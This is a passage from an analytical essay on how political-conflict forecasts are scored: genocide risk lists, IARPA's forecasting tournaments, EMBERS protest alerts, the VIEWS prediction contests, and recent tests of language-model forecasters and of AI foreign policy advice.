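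The hits are better evidence, because a random list of 15 countries would include at least four of the countries with UN warnings about 2 per cent of the time, and at least four of Genocide Watch's nine less than 1 per cent of the time. The 50 per cent result on the Task Force's data is very weak evidence, since one random list in five would have included at least one of the two countries.

The table also leaves out a success, Burundi, which was on the list and received a UN warning in 2015. Goldsmith and Butcher count it when they compare their list with another team's. With Burundi included, the list had five of the 13 countries, or 38 per cent.

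But some of these hits came before the forecast was published. The model's data ended in 2010, and the project published its list twenty months later. All four Genocide Watch hits date from 2011, as do the first UN warnings about Syria and Libya. The model's makers already knew about these crises when they published the list, even if nobody adjusted the model in response. After the list came out, nine countries received their first UN warning of the period, and three of them (the Central African Republic, Myanmar and Burundi) were on the list. That is still better than chance, which would have produced about one.

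The Central African Republic was at the top of the list. Goldsmith and Butcher note that the International Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, began to express serious concern about the country only after a coup in 2013. An official who relied on the list would have had several months' head start there, but would also have been watching Ecuador and Angola, which were on the list too.

The project's earlier backtests had produced AUCs of 0.89 and 0.92, so its performance did not fall sharply on later events as the random forest's had. Goldsmith and Butcher also compared their list with annual forecasts by the leading genocide scholars Barbara Harff and Ted Robert Gurr. In the three years they could compare, 18 per cent of the entries on the project's list received a UN warning in the same year, compared with 15 per cent of those on Harff and Gurr's, a difference that was not statistically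 significant.

Goldsmith and Butcher disclosed that they chose the extra measures themselves after the period had begun, and they reported all three. The choice still matters because the list's precision is four times as high when scored against UN warnings as when scored against the Task Force's data, and a UN warning is a much looser standard than a genocide. The project could have avoided the problem by stating in 2012 which source it would use to score the list.

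They also published a new list of 15 countries for 2016–2020 and urged intensive monitoring of them. Myanmar was no longer on the list. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began the campaign that drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh.

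## Forecasts recorded in advance and scored by others, 2011–2026

Goldsmith and Butcher chose the extra measures for scoring their genocide list after the forecast period had begun. From 2011, IARPA ran two programmes in which the agency set the questions and scoring rules first, forecasters then submitted dated forecasts, and someone else decided what had happened. Under these rules, Feder could not have decided after the event how close a forecast had to be to count as "on target", and nobody could have presented a forecast made on the third day of the Soviet coup as one made on the first.

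Researchers in Sweden and Norway have since tested war forecasts in much the same way. In their February 2025 ranking, a simple formula that repeats each country's past year came first.

### The human tournament and the Brier score

IARPA ran a tournament for human forecasters from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock had called for open competition between methods in his 2009 review of Bueno de Mesquita's book. Forecasters gave probabilities for questions with a clear answer and a deadline, such as whether a certain president would leave office before 1 July.

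The tournament used the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose three people answer the same ten questions and each favours the right answer on eight, but with different levels of confidence.

| Confidence in every answer | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
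| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

All three forecasters are right 80 per cent of the time, but the second has the best score because her confidence matches how often she is right. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

In his lecture slides *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, Schrodt (2017) summarises the Good Judgment Project's findings. A minority of forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, were consistently about 80 to 85 per cent accurate, and they were more accurate in teams. Prior expertise in the subject contributed only 2 per cent to the improvement in accuracy.

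Most importantly, Schrodt reports that the superforecasters stayed ahead over several years. Picking the best of many forecasters carries the same risk as picking the best of thirty models, because some of them will have been lucky. If luck had been the main reason for the superforecasters' lead, they would probably have fallen back towards the average on the next year's questions.

He also concludes that the superforecasters' accuracy was "similar to that of the PITF and ICEWS models". The percentages are similar, but they probably measure different things. His PITF figure is an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks countries. His ICEWS figure is probably the share of forecasts that were correct. He doesn't say what the superforecasters' 80 to 85 per cent measures.

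Even with a single definition, the comparison would fail because the questions had different base rates. In the Task Force's worldwide test, always answering "no" would have been right 98 per cent of the time. If 30 out of 100 tournament questions ended in "yes", the same rule would be right only 70 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 80 per cent would be worse than the rule in the first case and better in the second. Brier scores have the same problem, since always forecasting the base rate would score 0.017 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

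The questions also differed in difficulty. Questions with obvious answers are of little use in a tournament, whereas the Task Force's model got credit every year for predicting that Norway would stay stable. A fair comparison between superforecasters and the model would require giving both the same list of countries and the same deadline. Organisers now run such contests between human forecasters and language models too. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, professional forecasters beat the bots, but the margin was not statistically significant.

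### How IARPA scored forecasts of protests

IARPA's other programme, Open Source Indicators, ran from April 2012 to April 2015 and tested automated systems. Teams used public data such as tweets, news and web searches to forecast protests, elections and disease outbreaks. *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*, IARPA's one-page summary, reports that warnings of civil unrest came an average of eight days ahead of the news.

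The best-documented entrant is EMBERS, the system that shared the credit for forecasting the impeachment in Paraguay. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was scored. From November 2012, the system emailed each alert to IARPA and to MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, and the date of the email counted as the date of the forecast. Each alert gave the day and city of a predicted protest in one of ten Latin American countries, who would protest and why, whether there would be violence, and a probability. Each month, MITRE's analysts used newspaper reports to list the protests that had taken place, with no involvement from the EMBERS team.

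A program then paired an alert with a protest if the alert came before the newspaper report, the countries matched, and the predicted and actual dates were at most seven days apart. A stricter version also required the two places to be within 300 kilometres of each other. Each pair got up to one point for the date, the place, the type of event and the group.

Suppose an alert predicts a peaceful march by teachers over pay on 10 March. The march takes place on 12 March, in a different city in the same state, and turns violent. The alert gets 0.71 for the date, 0.67 for the place, 0.67 for the type of event and 1 for the group, for a total of 3.05 out of 4. The program paired alerts with protests to get the highest total score, using each alert and each protest at most once.

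Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, compare the system's results with IARPA's targets, shown here in brackets.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time in days | 3.9 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 9.8 (7) |
| Recall | 80% (50%) | 65% (65%) | 79% (80%) |
| Precision | 59% (50%) | 94% (65%) | 87% (80%) |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
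| Probability score, out of 1 | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |

EMBERS met most of the targets but missed the quality target every time. These results are much stronger evidence than an example a company selects, because every alert counted and the developers could not choose the cases.

High precision and recall were easier to achieve than they look. In a country with several protests a week, almost any alert will fall within seven days of one. If there are 50 alerts and 40 protests, each protest may match a different alert, which gives a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 80 per cent even if the alerts have the wrong cities and causes. When nearly any alert can match any protest, one of the two rates should be 100 per cent. This happened in seven of the ten countries in the month for which Ramakrishnan and colleagues give results by country. Recall was 100 per cent in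 six of them, and precision was 100 per cent in Paraguay.

The lead time runs from the alert to the newspaper report rather than to the protest itself, so an alert sent after a protest but before the report still counts as early. The average covers only matched alerts, many of which concerned protests that the organisers had announced. Muthiah and colleagues write that the largest protests are usually planned, and that announcements sometimes appear several weeks ahead. A program that finds such announcements in three languages saves an analyst a lot of reading, but it doesn't detect unrest that nobody has announced.

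The probability score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. It mostly reflects the share of alerts that had a match. In month 36, 87 per cent of alerts had one, and giving every alert a probability of 87 per cent would have scored 0.89, slightly more than EMBERS's 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.76 for month 12 and 0.94 for month 24, again higher than the system's own scores. However, nobody could have known the exact match rates in advance, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that alerts with higher probabilities did match more often.

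### What EMBERS added to recent history

The developers compared EMBERS with a simple model that issued alerts at the rate of protests over the previous three months. With the looser matching rule, EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on the four-point quality scale. With the 300-kilometre rule, it scored about 1.0 higher, so its advantage came largely from predicting where protests would take place. Its advantage was close to 0.5 in months with major uprisings, but the simple model did about as well in ordinary months.

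The team also tested EMBERS on surges in protest that recent history would not have suggested, and it predicted more of them than the simple model did. Such surges are the right kind of case to test, but the simple model was easy to beat on them because a model that copies the last three months cannot predict a surge.

EMBERS missed the start of the huge Brazilian protests of June 2013 but forecast their growth. About 68 per cent of its alerts in that period came from the part of the system that looks for announced protests.

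Some of EMBERS's failures had causes that a backtest might never have exposed. Protesters in Mexico chose 1 December 2014 because it was the anniversary of the president's inauguration, and they advertised it with the hashtag #1Dmx, which the software didn't recognise as a date. EMBERS predicted a nationwide protest that day but missed its size and the cities involved. In early 2015, the developers switched to a new program for reading dates. It did not support Portuguese, so they adapted its Spanish rules, but the adapted rules worked badly. EMBERS failed to forecast the sharp rise in protests in Brazil that March, when about a million people turned out.

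### VIEWS and its competitions

Protests happen every day, so three years were enough to score thousands of alerts, but wars are a harder test. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, which has published forecasts of armed conflict since July 2018. Hegre (2020) reports that the forecasts up to December 2019 did well compared with earlier out-of-sample tests on 2015–17. This is encouraging, given that the random forest's accuracy fell sharply on later years, although the VIEWS team scored its own forecasts.

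VIEWS then invited other researchers to compete in forecasting changes in the level of violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest, which had a scoring committee independent of both organisers and entrants. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries did worse, on common measures, than a model that always predicted no change, and that the best individual entries were complex. A few complex models therefore improved on the no-change model, but an official choosing a model before the contest would probably have picked one that did worse.

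PRIO emphasised that the combined entries did significantly better than the average single entry. This is a low standard, because when errors are squared, the average of several forecasts can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. A combined forecast should have to beat a forecast of "no change".

Thirteen teams entered the second contest, which was to forecast the number of deaths in each country in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers announced the format and measures in April 2023 and named the database that would supply the death counts. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries, the organisers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known.

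The organisers wanted a probability for every possible death toll, because a single number hides the risk that matters most. An expected toll of about one death a month could mean a few isolated killings, or a 1 per cent chance of a massacre. Teams could still submit a single number, which the organisers then turned into a set of probabilities with a standard formula. The main measure extends the Brier score to whole sets of probabilities:

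$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, *y* is the actual number, and the bracketed term is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Conflictology, one of the organisers' benchmarks, uses a country's last twelve monthly death tolls as its forecast. If a country had no deaths in nine of those months and 100 in each of the other three, Conflictology gives a 75 per cent chance of no deaths and a 25 per cent chance of 100. It scores 6.25 (0.25² × 100) if nobody dies the next month and 56.25 (0.75² × 100) if 100 people die. Over another year with the same mix of months, it would average 18.75, whereas always predicting zero would average 25.

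In February 2025, more than halfway through the contest, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a simple calculation from the previous year's deaths, ranked first for both countries and smaller areas. It was ahead of entries that included neural networks and a model that used more than six million newspaper articles. Some entries were close behind, and the ranking could still change.

Conflictology also cannot predict a new war in a country at peace, as Libya was before 2011. By design, it gives a probability of zero to any deaths in a country that has had none for twelve months. It could still lead because most countries at peace stay at peace and the score measures errors in numbers of deaths. A forecast that is 20 per cent too low for a war with 5,000 deaths a month adds far more to the error than completely missing a new war with 100. An entry that was better at predicting new wars could therefore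 have finished behind Conflictology.

The contest also had weaknesses. Hegre and colleagues planned to give about equal weight to the live forecasts and to backtests on 2018–2023, even though entrants could look up the outcomes for those years. For one entry, the modellers chose how much of each country's history to use by minimising the error "in the test set". If that test set was 2018–2023, the entry's backtest score overstates its accuracy. Because the organisers added Conflictology after the contest had opened, they did not make it the official standard that entries had to beat. That was fair to the entrants, but how a forecasting system compares with Conflictology still matters to anyone buying one.

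VIEWS looks better in a backtest reported in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a working paper that introduces a rival model. In that test, the 2020 version of VIEWS clearly beats "no change" on most measures, though less convincingly on the Brier score. How well VIEWS does therefore depends partly on the measure, as it did with the European Union decisions.

According to ReliefWeb (2025), VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. The obvious baseline is the previous year's ten deadliest countries, since large wars usually continue into the next year. PRIO (2025) published VIEWS forecasts for 2026 that ranked Ukraine, Palestine/Israel and Sudan highest, all of which were already at war. VIEWS predicted 28,300 deaths in Ukraine in 2026, compared with 59,600 already recorded there in 2025 when the forecast was made. PRIO acknowledges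 that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

### The Task Force's forecasts since 2005

The Task Force had a chance to build the longest live record of all, since officials had been using its forecasts from about 2005. Schrodt still listed it as active in February 2017, but he illustrated its accuracy with backtest results from the 2010 article. Scoring the forecasts officials received would require the original dated rankings.

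By then the Task Force's work had also become harder to check than when King and Zeng reviewed it. The Task Force had collected about 2,700 variables, some of them proprietary, and could not deposit the data in a public archive. Schrodt says this kept the results of its forecasting tournament out of the major journals, although a paper reporting them was available online.

### The price of waiting

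Live tests take a long time. The second VIEWS contest took more than two years, from the announcement of the rules to the end of the forecast period, to produce one year of outcomes. Hegre and colleagues added the backtests because, as they concede, a single year provides limited data and scores vary considerably over time.

For rare events, testing a model's accuracy can take longer than the model's useful life. Suppose officials want to know whether a model catches 86 per cent of onsets, as the Task Force's did in its backtest, or only 67 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting the higher figure, they would need about 30 onsets. At the 1995–2004 rate, these would take roughly 15 years to collect. By then the causes of instability might have changed, as Bowlsby and colleagues found, and the modellers would probably have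 replaced the model several times.

Independent judging also costs money. Muthiah and colleagues describe compiling MITRE's list of protests as the most labour-intensive part of the project, and they were looking for ways to automate it. A cheaper list would allow longer tests, but if the same software produced both the list and the forecasts, the same protests could be missing from both.

A warning also counts as a false alarm if a government acts on it and prevents the crisis. Schrodt thought this was unlikely to distort the scores soon, because hardly anyone had paid attention to the forecasts so far.

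These difficulties push organisers towards questions they can score. Schrodt advises choosing events that are neither too common nor too rare, since common events are easy to predict and rare ones provide too few cases. That is good advice for a test, but leaders often need to know about unprecedented events or the effects of their own decisions. A president considering whether to cut off aid to a government, for example, wants to know how much this would raise the risk of a coup. Organisers can ask for one forecast with the aid and another without it, but the president will choose only one policy, so nobody can ever score the other forecast.

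## Validating AI forecasters and advisors, 2023–2026

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, learn from large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary prose. An official can ask one how likely a coup is and what to do about it. By September 2026, the best forecasting systems built on these models were roughly as accurate as expert human forecasters in live tests. The makers of the bargaining model, the Task Force's model and ICEWS never published live results that strong. But most of the test questions were about events only months away, and a good score on them does not mean a system gives good advice.

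Base rates, false alarms and simple rival methods matter as much in judging a language model as they did in judging the older systems. The big change is that backtests, which made up most of the older systems' record, are now much harder to trust.

### Outcomes in the training text

Testing a language model on past events is difficult because its training text may already describe them, a problem researchers call contamination. A current model's answer to how likely a revolution in Egypt seemed in December 2010 will reflect thousands of articles about Mubarak's fall. To test its own model on 1995, the Task Force estimated the weights again from data up to 1994, which was a small calculation. A language model has billions of weights, and all of its training text helps to set them, so a developer who wanted a 1994 version would have to train a new model on only text from 1994 or earlier.

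Telling the model to ignore what happened next doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus of its own and others' tests, cites a paper that measured a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes.

Two safeguards that work for older kinds of model also fail for language models. DARPA could withhold its crisis ratings for 2005 and 2006, but a language model's training text would include news reports of those crises. Shuffling the outcomes would probably have exposed the leakage in the civil war studies, but it would not expose contamination. If an evaluator reassigned the wars to countries at random, a contaminated model's training text would no longer match the answers. The model would score no better than chance and pass the check, even though its score on the real wars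 was inflated.

Evaluators therefore usually test a model only on events after its cutoff, the date when its training text supposedly ends. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the text contains nothing later. They tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, it said there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't be sure that the model had seen later text, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and it may have guessed the date.

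A model's release date is a safer limit, since the training text can't describe anything later. But Paleka and colleagues found that the gap between cutoff and release was shrinking, and that developers were replacing models sooner. That leaves only a few months of events for a backtest. At the 1995–2004 rate, about one onset of instability would occur worldwide in six months.

### Later pages and questions chosen with hindsight

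Most forecasting systems also search the web, so a model whose training text doesn't contain the outcome can still find it there. Evaluators try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages from before the supposed date of the forecast. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and excluded pages dated after September, they still got a page that mentioned the prize, because the search engine had dated it to January. Pages with old dates can contain later news because website owners update them without changing the date and because current headlines appear beside old articles.

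Search results can also hint at later events when the pages really are old. A search for "October 7" limited to the years before 2022 returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became known for the attack on Israel only in 2023. Paleka and colleagues could only infer from examples that today's search engines rank old pages partly by what became important later. For comparison, they also searched for 18 June, the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and got no articles about the battle.

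Some developers delete pages that mention later events. This removes the obvious leaks, but it may also remove articles that originally pointed to the wrong outcome, which makes the remaining evidence look clearer than the full evidence was at the time.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator choosing questions with known answers in 2025 could include this one only if the answer was "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

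The same mistake favours systems that predict political crises too often. A test set by Halawi and colleagues included the question of whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Because the set contained only resolved questions, this one could be included only if the answer was "yes". A "no" could not be known until 2036. A system that always predicted war would get every such question right. Paleka and colleagues found that, for this reason, at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that set and at least 10 per cent in another required no forecasting. The remedy is to use only questions for which either answer could be known by the day of the test.

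Questions written from old news stories can give away their answers. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this in advance, so the answer is almost certainly "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same set and gave it no news. It answered up to 80 per cent of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

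### Claims of parity from backtests

These leaks are small compared with the contamination of a model that has read about every event in the test, but so are the margins in some published claims. In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety reported in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* that their system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a crowd of human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, until the researchers adjusted its probabilities with a standard formula for correcting over- and underconfidence. They did not adjust the crowd's forecasts. Another researcher tried the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result.

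*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a more carefully tested system. In two rounds of questions that had already been resolved, it scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster scored 0.111, where lower is better. Its developers acknowledged that 1.65 per cent of the search results contained leaked information. If leaks had given away the answers to 3 per cent of the questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, the leaks would have lowered the score by about 0.003, which is the system's whole lead. The developers also ran a live test, but said that its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the prediction markets it was competing with.

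### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices, temperatures and counts of violent events.

In October 2025 the best language model still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41 per cent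 of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference.

The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. FRI extrapolates from those answers to compare the superforecasters with systems that answered different questions later. FRI acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and has announced a new round for autumn 2026.

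Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, published a reply, *Not So Fast*, in July. It objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The objection is reasonable, though ForecastBench compares the AI systems with the superforecasters' median, which already combines their judgements.

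The company also asked whether the leading systems were mostly copying market prices. For each market question, the superforecasters could see the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. FRI ran its own basic models with and without that price. In 2025 FRI had reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices included in its instructions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used ForecastBench's public data to work out what score a forecaster would get by simply submitting that price. The scale converts a Brier score to an index on which 100 is perfect:

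$$\text{index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100$$

| Forecasts on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The market price in ForecastBench is comparable to the weighted mean in tests of the bargaining model, since both pool other people's judgements with no further modelling. When the basic models were given the price, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself, much as the bargaining model's forecasts were further from the outcomes than the weighted mean. Without the price, the basic models were barely better than always answering 50 per cent. They had no access to current news, though, so a full forecasting system would probably do better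 than they did without the price.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest, and each was significantly more accurate than the price when tested alone. Testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. But the superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 market questions, too few to show which of the two is better.

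Governments lack evidence of how well these systems do on questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular general will remain loyal or what a foreign minister will concede next week. The most important evaluation for an intelligence agency would therefore test the systems on the agency's own questions, without market prices.

### A live test on conflict

ForecastBench includes questions about political violence. In an early pool of 6,402 questions, Paleka and colleagues counted 3,220 from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. These questions follow two templates. The first is whether a country will have more events of a certain type in the next 30 days than in an average 30-day period over the previous 360 days. The second is whether it will have more than ten times the sum of that average and one.

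Someone could answer many of these questions correctly without knowing any politics. Suppose a country had no battles in nine of the past twelve months and 100 in each of the other three. Its monthly average is 25, and only three months were above it. If the next year is similar, always answering "no" to the first template would be right 75 per cent of the time. For most countries, "no" would be an even safer answer to the second template, which asks about a huge surge.

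In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions that programs had generated from data series, including ACLED's. FRI points out that these questions suit language models, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. A calculation based on the previous year's data, like Conflictology in the VIEWS contest, could also answer the ACLED questions. If FRI published that calculation's score next to the language models' scores, a buyer could see how much the models improve on it.

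### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus writes its own questions and compares a team of the best automated forecasters, or bots, with a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The bots did worse in each of the first four comparisons. A score below zero means the bots were less accurate than the Pros.

| Quarter | Bots' score against Pros | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
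| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

By the spring 2026 tournament, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, which is large for this field but still not enough to identify the best bot. Metaculus reports that the top ten bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9. The typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide, more than the difference between first and tenth place.

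On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

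The result was public, and the start-ups could not choose which forecasts counted. But the entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The rules also gave the most points to whoever was closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing start-ups, describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to the results of stringent head-to-head competitions.

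Any contest is also likely to overrate its winner. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions that all depend on one hidden event with even odds, such as an election. If the event happens, each question has a two-thirds chance of ending in "yes"; otherwise, it has a one-third chance. An honest forecaster should answer 50 per cent throughout, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who bets on the event by always answering two-thirds can expect 0.22 if it happens and 0.33 if it doesn't. The bet is worse on average (0.28), but in a large field somebody will have bet correctly, so the honest forecaster will never come first. A buyer should therefore give more weight to a bot's results over several seasons than to one victory.

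### Faster scoring

Speed is the best reason to think AI forecasters will be easier to judge than the older systems. A new ForecastBench entry gets a preliminary score once 225 of its questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An agency could put hundreds of its own questions to several systems in a day, save the answers unaltered, and have a useful comparison within three months. It could repeat the test whenever a developer released a new version.

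That would have been impossible with a panel of human experts or with Bueno de Mesquita's model, which needed new estimates from specialists for every issue.

The number of forecasts can exaggerate how much evidence there is, however. Dominus analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, but these were many systems' answers to only a few thousand questions. The questions are also related, since one war can change the answers about oil prices, elections and refugees. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

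$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A test of 1,000 questions with a correlation of only 0.05 between them provides about as much information as 20 independent questions. Spreading the questions over different subjects and months is the remedy.

Faster forecasters do not make rare events happen more often, so a proper test of recall on onsets of instability would still take about 15 years. Forecasts of distant events also take years to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would be cut in half by 2040. The system produced a probability of 7 per cent in five minutes, but the forecast can't be scored for another 14 years.

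Nearly all the new evidence concerns questions whose answers are known within months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. An agency could reasonably use a well-tested system to forecast protests in the next month before trusting it to forecast civil wars over a decade.

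### What sellers report

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government. Mantic has ranked well in live Metaculus tournaments, where it did not choose the questions or judge the answers. It also reported that extra training raised one model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 in a backtest on old Metaculus questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions that this model may not have produced the tournament results. If a government bought a third version, perhaps one with access to the government's secret reports, it would need to test that version too.

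Good Judgment, by contrast, claims that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in work for clients. It admits that the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can't see the cases, which is also a weakness of Stanley Feder's report on the CIA's forecasts.

Some companies instead cite trading profits as evidence of accuracy. FutureSearch has made 6 per cent since June on $100,000 by betting against prices that differ from its system's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues recommend this sort of test for a finished system, because copying the market earns nothing. But three months of modest profit could be luck. A founder of another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, one of the best returns in the site's history. But with millions of people using such sites, a few would have very high returns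 even if nobody had any skill. Preseen's bot did not make the top five in the Metaculus Cup that September.

### Why a good forecast may be bad advice

If a president deciding whether to cut off aid to a government gets a coup forecast for each option, evaluators can later score only the forecast for the option the president chose. Even perfect scores on many such forecasts would not show that the difference between the two forecasts is the effect of cutting off aid.

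Suppose there are 40 shaky governments, each with a 20 per cent risk of a coup, and 60 stable ones, each with a 2 per cent risk. Cutting aid does not change the risk, but donors are more likely to cut aid to the shaky governments.

| | Aid cut | Aid continued |
|---|---|---|
| Shaky governments | 30 | 10 |
| Stable governments | 10 | 50 |
| Expected coups | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Risk of a coup | 15.5% | 5.0% |

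A forecaster who puts the risk at 15.5 per cent for countries that lose their aid and 5 per cent for the rest will be right on average in both groups. A president who takes those numbers as advice will conclude that cutting aid triples the risk, when it has no effect. To measure the effect directly, donors would have to choose at random which of a set of similar countries lose aid, which no government is likely to do.

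AI systems may also be worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that FRI tested AI systems on such questions about a year before the article, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts the writer spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them. They were preparing a new test.

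Advice also depends on what the president wants. Two advisers who agree on every probability can still disagree about aid if one cares more about the risk of a coup and the other about the cost. Accuracy scores cannot settle that disagreement. The claims that the bargaining model had helped its clients were also hard to check, partly because nobody knew what would have happened without its advice.

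### A benchmark for foreign policy advice

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested the foreign policy advice that AI models give. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 invented scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers produced 66,473 questions by putting different countries into the same scenarios. Seven models from 2024 had to choose between two or three courses of action.

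In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void because it considers the terms unequal, and the disputed area contains key natural resources. The country can either accept that the treaty settles the matter or quickly send in troops to occupy the area. The benchmark records how often each model recommends force. It doesn't record whether force would have worked, and Jensen and colleagues say there is no correct answer to score against.

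The models differed widely. When there were three options, the smaller of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 recommended force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most restrained. With two options, three of the seven models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain, but none did so when advising China, Russia or India.

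These results are relevant to an official considering one of these models, but they are hard to interpret. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was an option. Calling it hawkish or cautious would be misleading without describing the options it was given. In the border dispute, a real adviser would probably also suggest mediation, which was not on the list.

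Some of the differences between countries may come from the scenarios rather than bias. In the border scenario, the United States faces Mexico, while China faces Russia, which has nuclear weapons. An adviser with no preference for either country might therefore recommend force less often to China. Jensen and colleagues got similar results when they analyzed only the scenarios that all five countries shared, but a shared scenario can still give each country a different opponent. A cleaner test would keep the opponent and the military balance the same and change only the name of the country asking for advice.

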